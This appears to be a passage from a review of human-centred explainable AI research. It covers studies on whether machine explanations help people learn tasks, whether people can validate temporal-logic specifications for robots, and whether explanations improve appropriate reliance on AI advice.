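Comprehensibility alone does not reveal whether an explanation taught anyone anything, because people might have done just as well without it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, therefore compare two groups:

explanatory effect = mean score after studying the machine's explanation − mean score after studying examples alone.

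Here are some invented scores for three rules:

| Rule | Examples alone | With the explanation | Explanatory effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 85% | +45 points |
| B | 90% | 92% | +2 points |
| C | 60% | 48% | −12 points |

Rule B has the highest comprehensibility, but people hardly needed its explanation. The explanation of rule A helped far more, even though people gave fewer right answers at the end. The explanation of rule C was harmful, because people would have done better without it. With small groups, a difference of 12 points could easily be chance, so researchers also need a statistical test.

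The method suits correct rules because it scores people on whether their answers are right for the task. People who perfectly learned a wrong rule from a machine would get low scores. The explanatory effect measures whether people can learn a task from a machine, not whether they can catch its mistakes.

### When a correct rule makes people worse

Ai and colleagues looked for harmful explanations in noughts and crosses. Their program learned a strategy for the player who goes first, using the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In plain English, the strategy is:

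1. To win in one move, complete a line.
2. To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
3. To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, provided that your opponent's block leaves you in a position you can win in two.

Three early trials, with undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and people recruited online, found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues think that the adults already knew noughts and crosses too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take territories and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the nine squares, so the same strategy works, but few people would recognise the game.

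Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in 15 rotated or flipped versions of the first set. During training, everyone found out which move was correct. Half also got an explanation of why, in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose initial scores were near the average, with 29 in each group.

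The explanations improved people's play when a win was two moves away, made no difference when it was one move away, and worsened their play when it was three moves away. If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least as large would arise by chance 2.8% of the time for the improvement and 0.5% of the time for the harm.

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation has to fall within two bounds to help.

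The bound on learning concerns how much a person can take in. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn a strategy by searching through possible ones, and they estimate the number of possibilities as

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

Here n is the number of rules in the strategy, m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p is the number of basic ideas it can use, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In this game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possible strategies by 4 × 2³, or 32. Two rules allow 1,024 strategies and four allow about a million. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules when written out in full, because it includes the strategy for winning in two. Seven rules allow about 34 billion strategies.

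Ai and colleagues estimated people's limit by asking them to describe their strategies in writing. The estimate was two rules for the people recruited online and four for a group of university students. No one in either group gave a good description of how to win in three moves.

The bound on use concerns the mental work of applying a rule. Ai and colleagues measure this work by counting the symbols a person has to process. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself, and working out a single legal move takes 34. They then compare the rule's total with the total for solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. The rule for winning in two moves saves work because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply. The rule for winning in one move doesn't, because anyone who knows the game already looks for a move that completes a line.

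| To win in | Few enough rules to learn? | Less work than solving it unaided? | Effect of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one move | yes | no | none |
| two moves | yes | yes | better play |
| three moves | no | yes | worse play |

A correct explanation can do harm even though people are free to ignore it. Ai and colleagues think this happened because people learned only part of the longer strategy. Noughts and crosses shows how that can go wrong. Suppose X holds the top-left corner, O holds the top-middle square, and it is X's turn. If X takes the bottom-left corner, O has to block the left column. X then takes the centre, which makes two pairs, and O can block only one of them.

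A player who remembers only "make one pair" might take the bottom-right corner instead. That also makes exactly one pair, but O blocks it in the centre, which gives O a pair too. X then has to defend, and O can get a draw. Without the half-remembered rule, the player might have looked further ahead.

The evidence for harm is statistically fairly strong, but it comes from one small group and one type of position. The students' results cannot confirm it because the analysis included only nine of them. Ai and colleagues also estimated people's limits from the same trial they used to test the theory, so a new trial would need to test whether limits set in advance predict which explanations do harm. The formula counts possible strategies as if people were searching blindly, even though the explanation has just shown them the answer. A limit of two or four rules may therefore apply only to this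 game and these explanations, but the trial does show that a correct, readable explanation can make people worse at a task.

### Teaching the parts first

A long strategy may be easier to learn in stages. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this by teaching people without a programming background to put objects in order of weight using a balance. The efficient method, merge sort, relies on the simpler skill of merging two rows that are already in order. A person compares the lightest object in each row, moves the lighter one to a new row, and repeats. To sort the weights 7, 3, 9 and 1, the person first makes two ordered pairs, (3, 7) and (1, 9), then merges them into 1, 3, 7, 9.

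People who learned to merge before they learned to sort did better than those who learned to sort first. Novices who learned to merge first rediscovered strategies that split the problem into smaller ones. Those who also studied explanations based on the machine's rules adapted their strategies further and performed better.

The researchers think that people who know how to merge have fewer possible sorting methods to consider. The earlier formula shows roughly how large such a reduction could be. People who learn a seven-rule strategy in the Island Game all at once face 34 billion possibilities. If they learn four rules first and then treat the result as a third basic idea while learning the other three, the two stages have about 2.3 million possibilities in total. A designer could apply this by teaching a new teammate when a cobot fetches materials before explaining how it chooses between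 wood and stone.

### Explanations written by language models

In the Island Game study, researchers turned the program's rules into explanations by hand, which takes expert effort for every new task. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this work with language models. A learning program produced the rules, two models translated them into plain English, and another model combined the two versions into one explanation. Three models then scored the results.

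The task was to find a faulty component with as few tests as possible. For example, a battery might be connected to a lightbulb through a row of eight gates, one of which is broken. Supplying extra power halfway along bypasses the first four gates. If the bulb lights, the fault is among those four; otherwise it is among the last four. This test halves the possibilities whatever the result, whereas a test after the first gate will probably rule out only one.

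Ai and colleagues scored each choice by the information it would be expected to give, which is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of possible faults in the smaller group. Testing halfway makes p equal to 1/2 and scores 1. Testing after the first gate makes p equal to 1/8 and scores about 0.54. Some circuits had no test that split the faults evenly, so the researchers rescaled the scores to give the best available choice a 1.

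The judges preferred the models' explanations to hand-written templates from the Island Game and sorting studies, even though people had learned from explanations written that way. They also gave high scores to some explanations with a serious mistake. For one of the three lessons, several of the top-scoring explanations ignored how the circuit was connected, so the researchers had to pick a correct one.

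The trial's analysis included 144 people, of whom 40 studied examples alone, 62 also had the models' explanations, and 42 had short explanations written by experts. All learned on circuits and then took tests on circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works for all three. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, the groups did not differ significantly on any test, so neither kind of explanation showed a clear benefit.

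Ai and colleagues then looked at smaller groups. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, those with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than both those who had studied alone and those with the models' explanations. People with the models' explanations did no better than those who had studied alone. People who had done worse on their first attempt did not show this benefit from expert explanations.

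This result is tentative, but it justifies another trial. The 56 people were spread over three groups, so each comparison involved only a few dozen, and one attempt is a rough measure of ability. The researchers also divided people by reading time and looked separately at difficult questions, and each extra division of the data makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. The results for strong starters on circuits only just reached the usual threshold for significance after a correction for multiple comparisons.

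If the difference is real, length is a likely reason. The experts stated the main decision rule briefly, while the models' explanations were better organised but wordy. The judges' criteria included depth and level of detail, which favour long explanations, and did not penalise explanations more complicated than the task. People may well learn more from newer models' explanations, but a high score from other models would not be good evidence of that.

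## Can people tell from the rules whether a machine will go wrong?

Someone who can follow a machine's rules may still be unable to tell whether those rules will ever let it fail. In two experiments, people judged this for simple games and did only 12 to 15 percentage points better than random guessing. Computers can do much of the checking, but only after a person has stated exactly what counts as failure, which people also find difficult.

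### "Always" and "eventually"

Researchers who study this question often use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things unfold over time. Suppose a robot has to cross a grid to a flag without entering the square where a guard stands. Its rules might be "always stay out of the guard's square" and "eventually reach the flag". "Always" means at every step, and "eventually" means at one step or more. Linear temporal logic abbreviates them as G and F:

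G(not guard) and F(flag).

Signal temporal logic, the language of the capture-the-flag study, adds time limits and can handle measurements such as position and speed. For example,

G[0,20](not guard) and F[0,30](flag)

means that the robot must stay out of the guard's square from step 0 to step 20, and must be at the flag at some step from 0 to 30.

People can write such rules themselves or have a program learn them from examples of good and bad behaviour (*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, 2026). Learned rules can be hard to relate to anything familiar. For example, Siu and colleagues quote one that includes the condition that a coordinate z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

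### One plan or every plan

The building helper's four rules specify one action for each situation, so a person can predict the action by looking it up. The robot's rules only set limits, and many different plans stay within them. To validate the rules, a person has to decide whether every plan that obeys them is acceptable.

Suppose the robot loses if it enters the guard's square before reaching the flag, or if it has not reached the flag by step 30. The rules with time limits are then invalid, because a robot can obey both and still lose. A robot that walks around the guard and reaches the flag at step 12 obeys them and wins. Another robot could wait until step 20, cross the guard's square at step 21 and carry on to the flag, and it would lose without breaking either rule. Changing the 20 to 30 fixes the rules.

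A person can reject a set of rules after finding one bad plan that it permits, but can approve it only if every permitted plan is good. If the robot can stay still or move in one of four directions at each step, there are up to 5³⁰ (about 900 billion billion) sequences of 30 moves. Nobody can check them one by one, so a person has to reason about what all the permitted plans have in common.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

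In their 2023 study, Siu and colleagues gave 62 people 30 of these problems each. Each problem showed a starting position and a specification, which is a set of rules that the blue team's plans had to obey. Any red players stood still. Participants chose from three answers: the specification was valid, it was invalid because blue could obey it and lose, or it was invalid because no plan could obey it. Before starting, they read an explanation of the notation and did practice questions with feedback.

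On average, they got 45% right. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English text, and several said it helped to have the symbols spelled out, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot explain all of the difficulty. Longer or more deeply nested specifications did not lead to significantly more mistakes either, although all the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

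People were biased towards approving specifications. They approved more often than they rejected, both when the specification was valid and when it allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large, at 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations respectively. Wrongly approving a specification is usually more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets through a machine that can fail. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the guard example, a person who finds the 12-step route and stops there will approve the faulty rules.

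People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. The 13 who knew these methods well did not give a significantly different mix of answers from everyone else, so there is no sign that training made them less inclined to approve. Their confidence was high whether they were right or wrong.

Siu and colleagues describe similar findings from experiments in the 1990s, in which Rick Vinter and others tested computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. These experts sometimes fell back on the habits of everyday language, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. Their accuracy depended more on years of experience than on the kind of training they had.

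### Trained readers on an easier task

People do much better when they only have to judge one run, meaning one sequence of events. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students in a logic course and researchers who had used linear temporal logic. In one task, participants saw a formula and a run of a panel with coloured lights, and judged whether the run obeyed the formula. Misconceptions appeared in about 11% of 728 answers. The same people made more mistakes when they translated formulas into English (15% to 24% wrong, depending on the group) and when they wrote formulas from English descriptions (28% to 47% wrong).

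Two years later, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found the same order of difficulty. They tested three groups who knew temporal logic and one class of students who were new to it:

| Task | Wrong answers, trained groups | Wrong answers, new students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether one run obeys a formula | 2–8% | 20–27% |
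| Describe a formula in English | 16–20% | 39–48% |
| Write a formula from English | 21–34% | 63–66% |

The trained groups and the new students answered different questions, so the table is better for comparing tasks than for comparing groups.

These results do not contradict the capture-the-flag study, because the readers here had more training, chose between only two answers, and did not have to consider plans other than the one on the page. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case but one, a group of 11 students judging runs that broke the formula. That exception fits a bias towards approving, but the group was very small.

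Some of the errors also help explain why English translations are less useful than they look. In temporal logic, "red until blue" requires the blue light to come on eventually, but in everyday English a person can wait until a bus comes even if it never does. About half of one class read the formula in the everyday way. A reader who makes that mistake about a robot will misjudge whether its rules guarantee that it ever finishes its job.

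Greenman and colleagues began their research after two of them watched a roboticist introduce temporal logic at a seminar. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, even though many in the audience knew some temporal logic.

### Does it help to draw the plans?

People may approve bad specifications because they stop at the first winning plan, so making them look for more might help. Siu and colleagues tried this in a follow-up led by Isabelle Hurley, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024). In a simpler game, a blue piece had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of any red piece. Each of the 55 participants judged whether ten specifications were valid.

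A control group just gave answers. Two other groups first had to draw plans that obeyed the specification. They needed three winning plans to answer "valid" or one losing plan to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program rejected any plan that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
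| Drew plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing plans took much longer but did not significantly improve accuracy. The groups had only about 15 people each after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the experiment could have missed an improvement of several points. The overall score was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier study, but this study offered two answers instead of three, which raises the expected score from random guessing by 17 points.

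The drawings show why the exercise was not enough. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the specification they were supposed to obey. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plans that obeyed it. This makes sense because a faulty specification usually allows plenty of winning plans, so a person can draw three of them correctly and approve it. Another person can correctly reject it for a bad reason, because they drew a losing plan that the specification does not allow.

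A few participants found a better method. One searched for failures, as validation requires. This person imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, checked whether the rules would let it, and then checked whether it could run out of time.

The follow-up did not find the earlier bias towards approving, as participants were not significantly less accurate on invalid specifications than on valid ones. The bias may depend on the game or on the number of answers, and ten questions per person may have been too few to detect it. The confidence results were similar to the first study's, with none of the three groups significantly more confident when right. People with more background in science and engineering tended to be more confident, and this link was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

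### Claims that nobody had tested

Many researchers had assumed that people could use temporal logic in this way. Siu and colleagues searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic and words such as "interpretable". They found 25 that claimed temporal logic made systems understandable to people. Three cited social science research in support, but none used that research to design its method. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than its authors could understand the rules.

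The search covered one database and a few keywords, so it may have missed exceptions. But researchers in other parts of explainable AI also often skip such tests. Suh and colleagues read 237 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned evaluation by people, and 109 did not include any. In some of those 109, the researchers claimed that their method needed no experiment because it was explainable by design.

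A person can know what each symbol in a set of formal rules means and still not see what the symbols together allow. The claim that people can tell from the rules whether a machine will go wrong usually rests on every symbol having an exact meaning. That is a real advantage over a neural network, where a weight in the middle has no such meaning.

### How far the results apply

Siu and colleagues don't claim that people checking real robots would also score 45%. The task was new to all the participants, including the logicians, who rarely check specifications by hand. Each experiment took a single session, whereas most of the evidence that active exercises help students comes from courses lasting a term or more. An inspector with years of practice might do much better.

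The stakes were also low. Participants earned more money for correct answers but lost nothing by approving a dangerous specification. A professional who might lose a job or injure someone could be more careful. Professionals would also know roughly, from experience, how often the systems they check are faulty, which participants did not.

The wording may also have made the task harder. In the follow-up, the researchers deliberately described places by their coordinates. A rule such as "always stay more than two squares from any red piece" would have been much easier to judge, because the danger is explicit. Designers should probably express rules in the terms of the task when they can, although learned rules often come as coordinates and thresholds.

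In other ways, the experiments were easier than real work. The red pieces never moved, the maps were small, and everyone knew exactly what counted as winning. The owner of a household robot would have to judge longer rules for a home where people and pets move about, and would probably not have months of practice. The studies are therefore weak evidence about experienced inspectors, but good evidence against assuming that non-experts can validate a machine just because they can read its rules.

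### What a computer can check

A computer could have answered every question in both games, because winning was exactly defined. A program called a model checker, much like the one that found the flaw in the Pong-playing tree, searches for a run that obeys the machine's rules but breaks a stated requirement. It either finds one or proves that none exists. In the guard example, it would find a run like the one that waits until step 20.

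POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* describes a tool of this type for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Its guarantees hold only up to set bounds, so it could miss a failure beyond them. Checking can also be slow. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that reasoning in linear temporal logic is demanding even in standard settings, and in the worst case the work can grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

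Engineers call this kind of check verification, which means testing a system against its stated requirements. It does not show whether the requirements are right. The follow-up study used winning a game as a stand-in for goals that are much harder to write down, such as watching out for cyclists. It cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from mistakes in carrying them out.

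Writing requirements is also the task on which Greenman and colleagues' trained participants made the most mistakes. The most common error in the 2022 study was to leave out an "always". Without it, the formula for "if the guard is near, stop" applies only at the first step, so a model checker will confirm that the robot meets the requirement even if the robot walks into the guard at the second step. Greenman and colleagues point out that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, the model checker will find no counterexample.

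Some newer systems translate a person's instructions into temporal logic automatically. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot planner that does this and then builds a plan to satisfy the translation. The plan is correct only relative to the translation, the objects the system matched to the person's words, and its model of what the robot's actions do. A person has to inspect the translation and the matched objects to see whether they express the intended task, which again means reading formal rules.

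Language models can help write requirements, but not yet reliably enough to make this inspection unnecessary. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) used model-written specifications to predict whether programs met their requirements. The predictions did worse than guessing, even after the researchers removed specifications with syntax errors. Much of the error came from rejecting correct programs, because the method counted a program as correct only if a checker could prove it met the specification.

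### Helping people find the failures

Siu and colleagues suggest that designers show people several specifications and ask which one is valid, instead of asking whether a single specification is valid. This might counter the bias towards approving, since a person cannot approve all of them. It would work only if the set included a valid specification or an option to reject them all. Otherwise, people would choose the least bad one.

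They also suggest showing example runs next to the rules. Some tools for specialists already do this. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes a tool called Alloy, which draws examples that satisfy or break a specification so that experts in the subject can spot errors. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a similar tool for signal temporal logic, which helped the researchers find gaps between their formulas and what they meant, even though they had backgrounds in logic. These are reports from users, not experiments. In both cases a computer chose the examples, whereas the participants in the follow-up had to think of their own, and many kept to plans that worked.

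Since most runs of a faulty specification may be harmless, the choice of examples is important. Siu and colleagues propose showing edge cases, which a computer could find by scoring how narrowly each run obeys the rules. For the rule "stay out of the guard's square from step 0 to step 20", the score could be

the smallest distance between robot and guard from step 0 to step 20.

A robot that never comes closer to the guard than four squares scores 4, and one that passes right beside the guard scores 1. A run with a low score is worth watching. *SPECOLA* (2026) uses scores like this to choose which of hundreds of simulated robot runs a researcher should watch.

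Such scores can miss the most important failure, which is a fault in the rule itself. A robot that stays four squares away until step 20 and then walks into the guard also scores 4, because the rule no longer applies after step 20. Low scores only show where a robot comes close to breaking the rule as written. If the designer can state that the robot must never touch the guard before reaching the flag, a model checker will find the bad run. Otherwise, a person has to notice that the rule is incomplete.

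People may be able to learn to look for plans that obey the rules and still end badly. Both studies suggest borrowing from professions that look for loopholes, such as auditing and law, and the follow-up proposes testing whether people from those professions do better than logicians. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that addresses errors in reading the logic itself, using exercises based on common misconceptions and adapted to each learner. It could stop someone from misreading "until", but looking for plans that end badly is a separate skill.

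## Do readable models and explanations help people trust a machine the right amount?

Taking advice from a machine is easier than validating its rules, because a person can judge one recommendation at a time. Most experiments have not found that readable models and explanations help people see which recommendations to reject, though researchers hoped they would. Explanations often make people follow a machine more, whether it is right or wrong. In some experiments, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its largest mistakes.

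### Why more trust is not the goal

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that most earlier research looked for ways to get people to follow more of a machine's advice. That goal makes sense if the advice is always right, as in simple arithmetic, or if a seller profits whenever a customer follows it, whether or not it is good. But medical programs make mistakes, and a doctor who would have diagnosed a cancer on her own harms her patient if she drops the diagnosis because a program disagrees.

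How closely a person should follow a machine depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose a program reads scans correctly 90% of the time and a person 80%, and the person can't tell which of the program's answers are likely to be wrong. The person should follow it every time, even though one answer in ten will be wrong. But if the program tends to misread scans from one type of scanner, a person who knows this can override it for those scans and follow it for the rest. Together they may be right more than 90% of the time.

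People can follow advice they don't trust and ignore advice they do trust, so a rise in trust doesn't show that they have become better at using advice. A rise in how often they follow advice doesn't show this either.

### Two rates of reliance

To measure appropriate reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have people decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the machine's advice. They count only cases in which the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is correct. When the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on their own judgement. This gives two rates:

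switching rate = wrong decisions that the person changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong decisions that met correct advice

resisting rate = correct decisions that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct decisions that met wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues call the switching rate relative AI reliance and the resisting rate relative self-reliance. A person who always followed the machine would have a switching rate of 100% and a resisting rate of 0%. With perfectly appropriate reliance, both rates would be 100%.

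In an invented example, a doctor decides whether to admit each of 100 patients, sees a program's advice, and decides again. At first, she and the program are each right about 70 patients. Both are right about 50 and both are wrong about 10. Only the program is right about another 20, and only the doctor is right about the remaining 20. She never changes a decision that the program agrees with.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
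| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches to correct advice | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Resists wrong advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Correct final decisions | 50 + 10 + 16 = 76 | 50 + 16 + 10 = 76 |

With explanations, the doctor follows the program in 26 of the 40 disagreements instead of 14, but she makes just as many mistakes. A researcher who measured only accuracy would think the explanations had no effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both rates and also measures accuracy over the disagreements alone. Here, that accuracy is 26 out of 40 with or without explanations, so it would not show the change either.

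The result changes with a better program. Suppose the program is right for 80 patients and the doctor for 60. In 30 cases only the program is right, and in 10 only the doctor is. If the explanations change her two rates exactly as before, her correct decisions rise from 73 to 79. The explanations seem to have helped, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. She follows the program more often, and it is usually right. Letting the program decide alone would have been slightly better, with 80 correct decisions.

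Experiments have found trade-offs between switching and resisting. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had a higher switching rate than people who saw only which features mattered, but a lower resisting rate than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain, with likely ranges of 0.3% to 32.9% for switching and 1.0% to 24.6% for resisting. In an experiment with 200 people by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected the switching rate but had no significant effect on the resisting rate, according to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023).

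### A readable model of flat prices

These studies mostly added explanations to a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model's advice better when they can read the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model.

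Some participants had a model that predicted the prices of flats from two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw a black box. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so anyone who saw the weights could work out its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each flat, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test flats. Any differences in behaviour should therefore come from how the researchers presented the model.

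In the first experiment, participants practised on ten flats. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two flats had odd layouts, with one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model priced these far too high because it took no account of how many bedrooms went with the bathrooms. It valued the flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than a flat of the same size with one.

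People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output more accurately than everyone else, as one would expect of a model with so few steps.

**Following good advice.** On ordinary flats, people with the readable two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. In the first experiment, people with the readable model said they were slightly more confident in its predictions, but the difference was not significant in the second.

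**Catching large mistakes.** People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom flat than people with a black box did. For the two-bathroom flat, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction, but a later analysis found that people who saw the weights made larger errors. People with no model estimated that flat's price better than people with one, although having a model had helped on ordinary flats.

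The other three experiments tested possible reasons for this result:

| Experiment | People | What changed | How people who saw the weights handled the three-bathroom flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Corrected the model less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
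| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about odd layouts | Corrected the model less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The second experiment showed that New York's high prices were not to blame. In the third, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

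Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward a prediction they are shown. Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, so their weight of advice is 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box either. Nor did it matter whether the black box's predictions were labeled "Model" or "Human Expert".

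Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think displaying the weights drew attention away from the flats themselves. Another possible reason is that people with the readable model had just guessed the inflated price it would predict, and their own estimates stayed close to that guess. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still corrected the model less, so the guess cannot be the whole reason. The warning improved everyone's estimates, but it told people exactly which feature was odd. In practice, a designer would need another program to recognise unusual cases.

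The experiments covered one simple kind of model and one task, and participants received a fixed fee, so they earned nothing extra by taking more care. The readable weights were useful to the researchers, who invented the three-bathroom flat after noticing how much a bathroom added to the model's predicted price. A readable model may therefore help someone looking for its failures, even if it distracts someone pricing twelve flats.

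### Are people and AI better together?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier research had a problem like the one with the better program above. They listed eight studies of explanations, and in every one the AI did better alone than people did with its help. When that is so, anything that makes people follow the AI more will tend to improve their decisions. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 51.1% accuracy unaided and 74.6% with help, while the AI scored 87.0%. In the flat-price study, also on the list, people's average error was $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it, while the model's was $200,000.

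Bansal and colleagues set up a test in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 reasoning questions from an American law school entrance exam. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions right. Participants earned money for every correct answer and, for reviews, a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

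Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some people saw nothing else. For reviews, others also saw highlights on the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, according to a post-hoc method called LIME. A few groups saw highlights or short arguments that the researchers prepared by hand.

People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence score. For beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw only the confidence score and 88% when people also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer.

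For beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference hidden in the averages. But for book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on ones that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught people to be careful.

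They also tried explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. People always saw the case for the AI's answer, and when its confidence was low, they also saw the case for the second most likely answer. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Even in the less confident half, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews, so the second argument cast doubt on correct answers more often than on wrong ones. People who rejected an answer also had to find the right one themselves.

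Explanations prepared by hand did no better than LIME's highlights, so poor highlights are probably not the main reason for the result. The researcher who prepared the handmade ones had looked for convincing phrases. Bansal and colleagues point out that making explanations as convincing as possible may be the wrong goal, because they would also convince people of wrong answers.

### What meta-analyses found

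*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, since the result of a single experiment may depend on its task. People with AI did better than people alone, with a pooled effect of 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

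Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Neither did showing its confidence. The relative strength of the two partners mattered much more:

| Comparison with the better of person and AI alone | Pooled effect |
| --- | --- |
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Experiments in which people were better alone | +0.46 |
| Experiments in which the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

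In one set of experiments on pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the same researchers used fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to override the machine.

Explanations could still matter in some cases despite this finding. The analysis compared experiments that also differed in other ways, and it treated all explanations as one group, so the average could be close to zero if some help and others harm. The results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on factors such as the type of AI, which they had too few studies to test. Their suggestion that researchers put less effort into studying explanations therefore doesn't follow from this result alone.

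The same team later pooled 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots, and found much the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations.

This result is encouraging, but it does not show that explanations make people better at rejecting wrong advice. The researchers report no similar link when the team is compared with the better of the person and the AI. If explanations only made people follow a stronger AI more often, people would do better than they do alone, but the team would not beat the AI. The researchers also call this part of their analysis exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and AI agents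 selected the papers and extracted the figures.

### When explanations helped

Schemmer and colleagues tabulated ten results from five earlier studies on whether explanations improve appropriate reliance. Explanations improved it in three, made it worse in three and had no effect in four. The type of explanation did not determine the outcome. Showing which features counted most towards an individual prediction helped in two of the studies, did harm in two and made no difference in one.

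How hard it is to check the answer may account for some of this variation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) predicts that an explanation helps when it makes thinking through the task less work. It should make no difference on an easy task, where people can check the machine's answer just as quickly without it, but on a harder task it may save enough effort to make checking worthwhile. A list of influential words seldom makes checking easier, because people still have to read the whole review to know whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also argues that explanations are useful mainly when they let people verify the answer, and finds that most do not.

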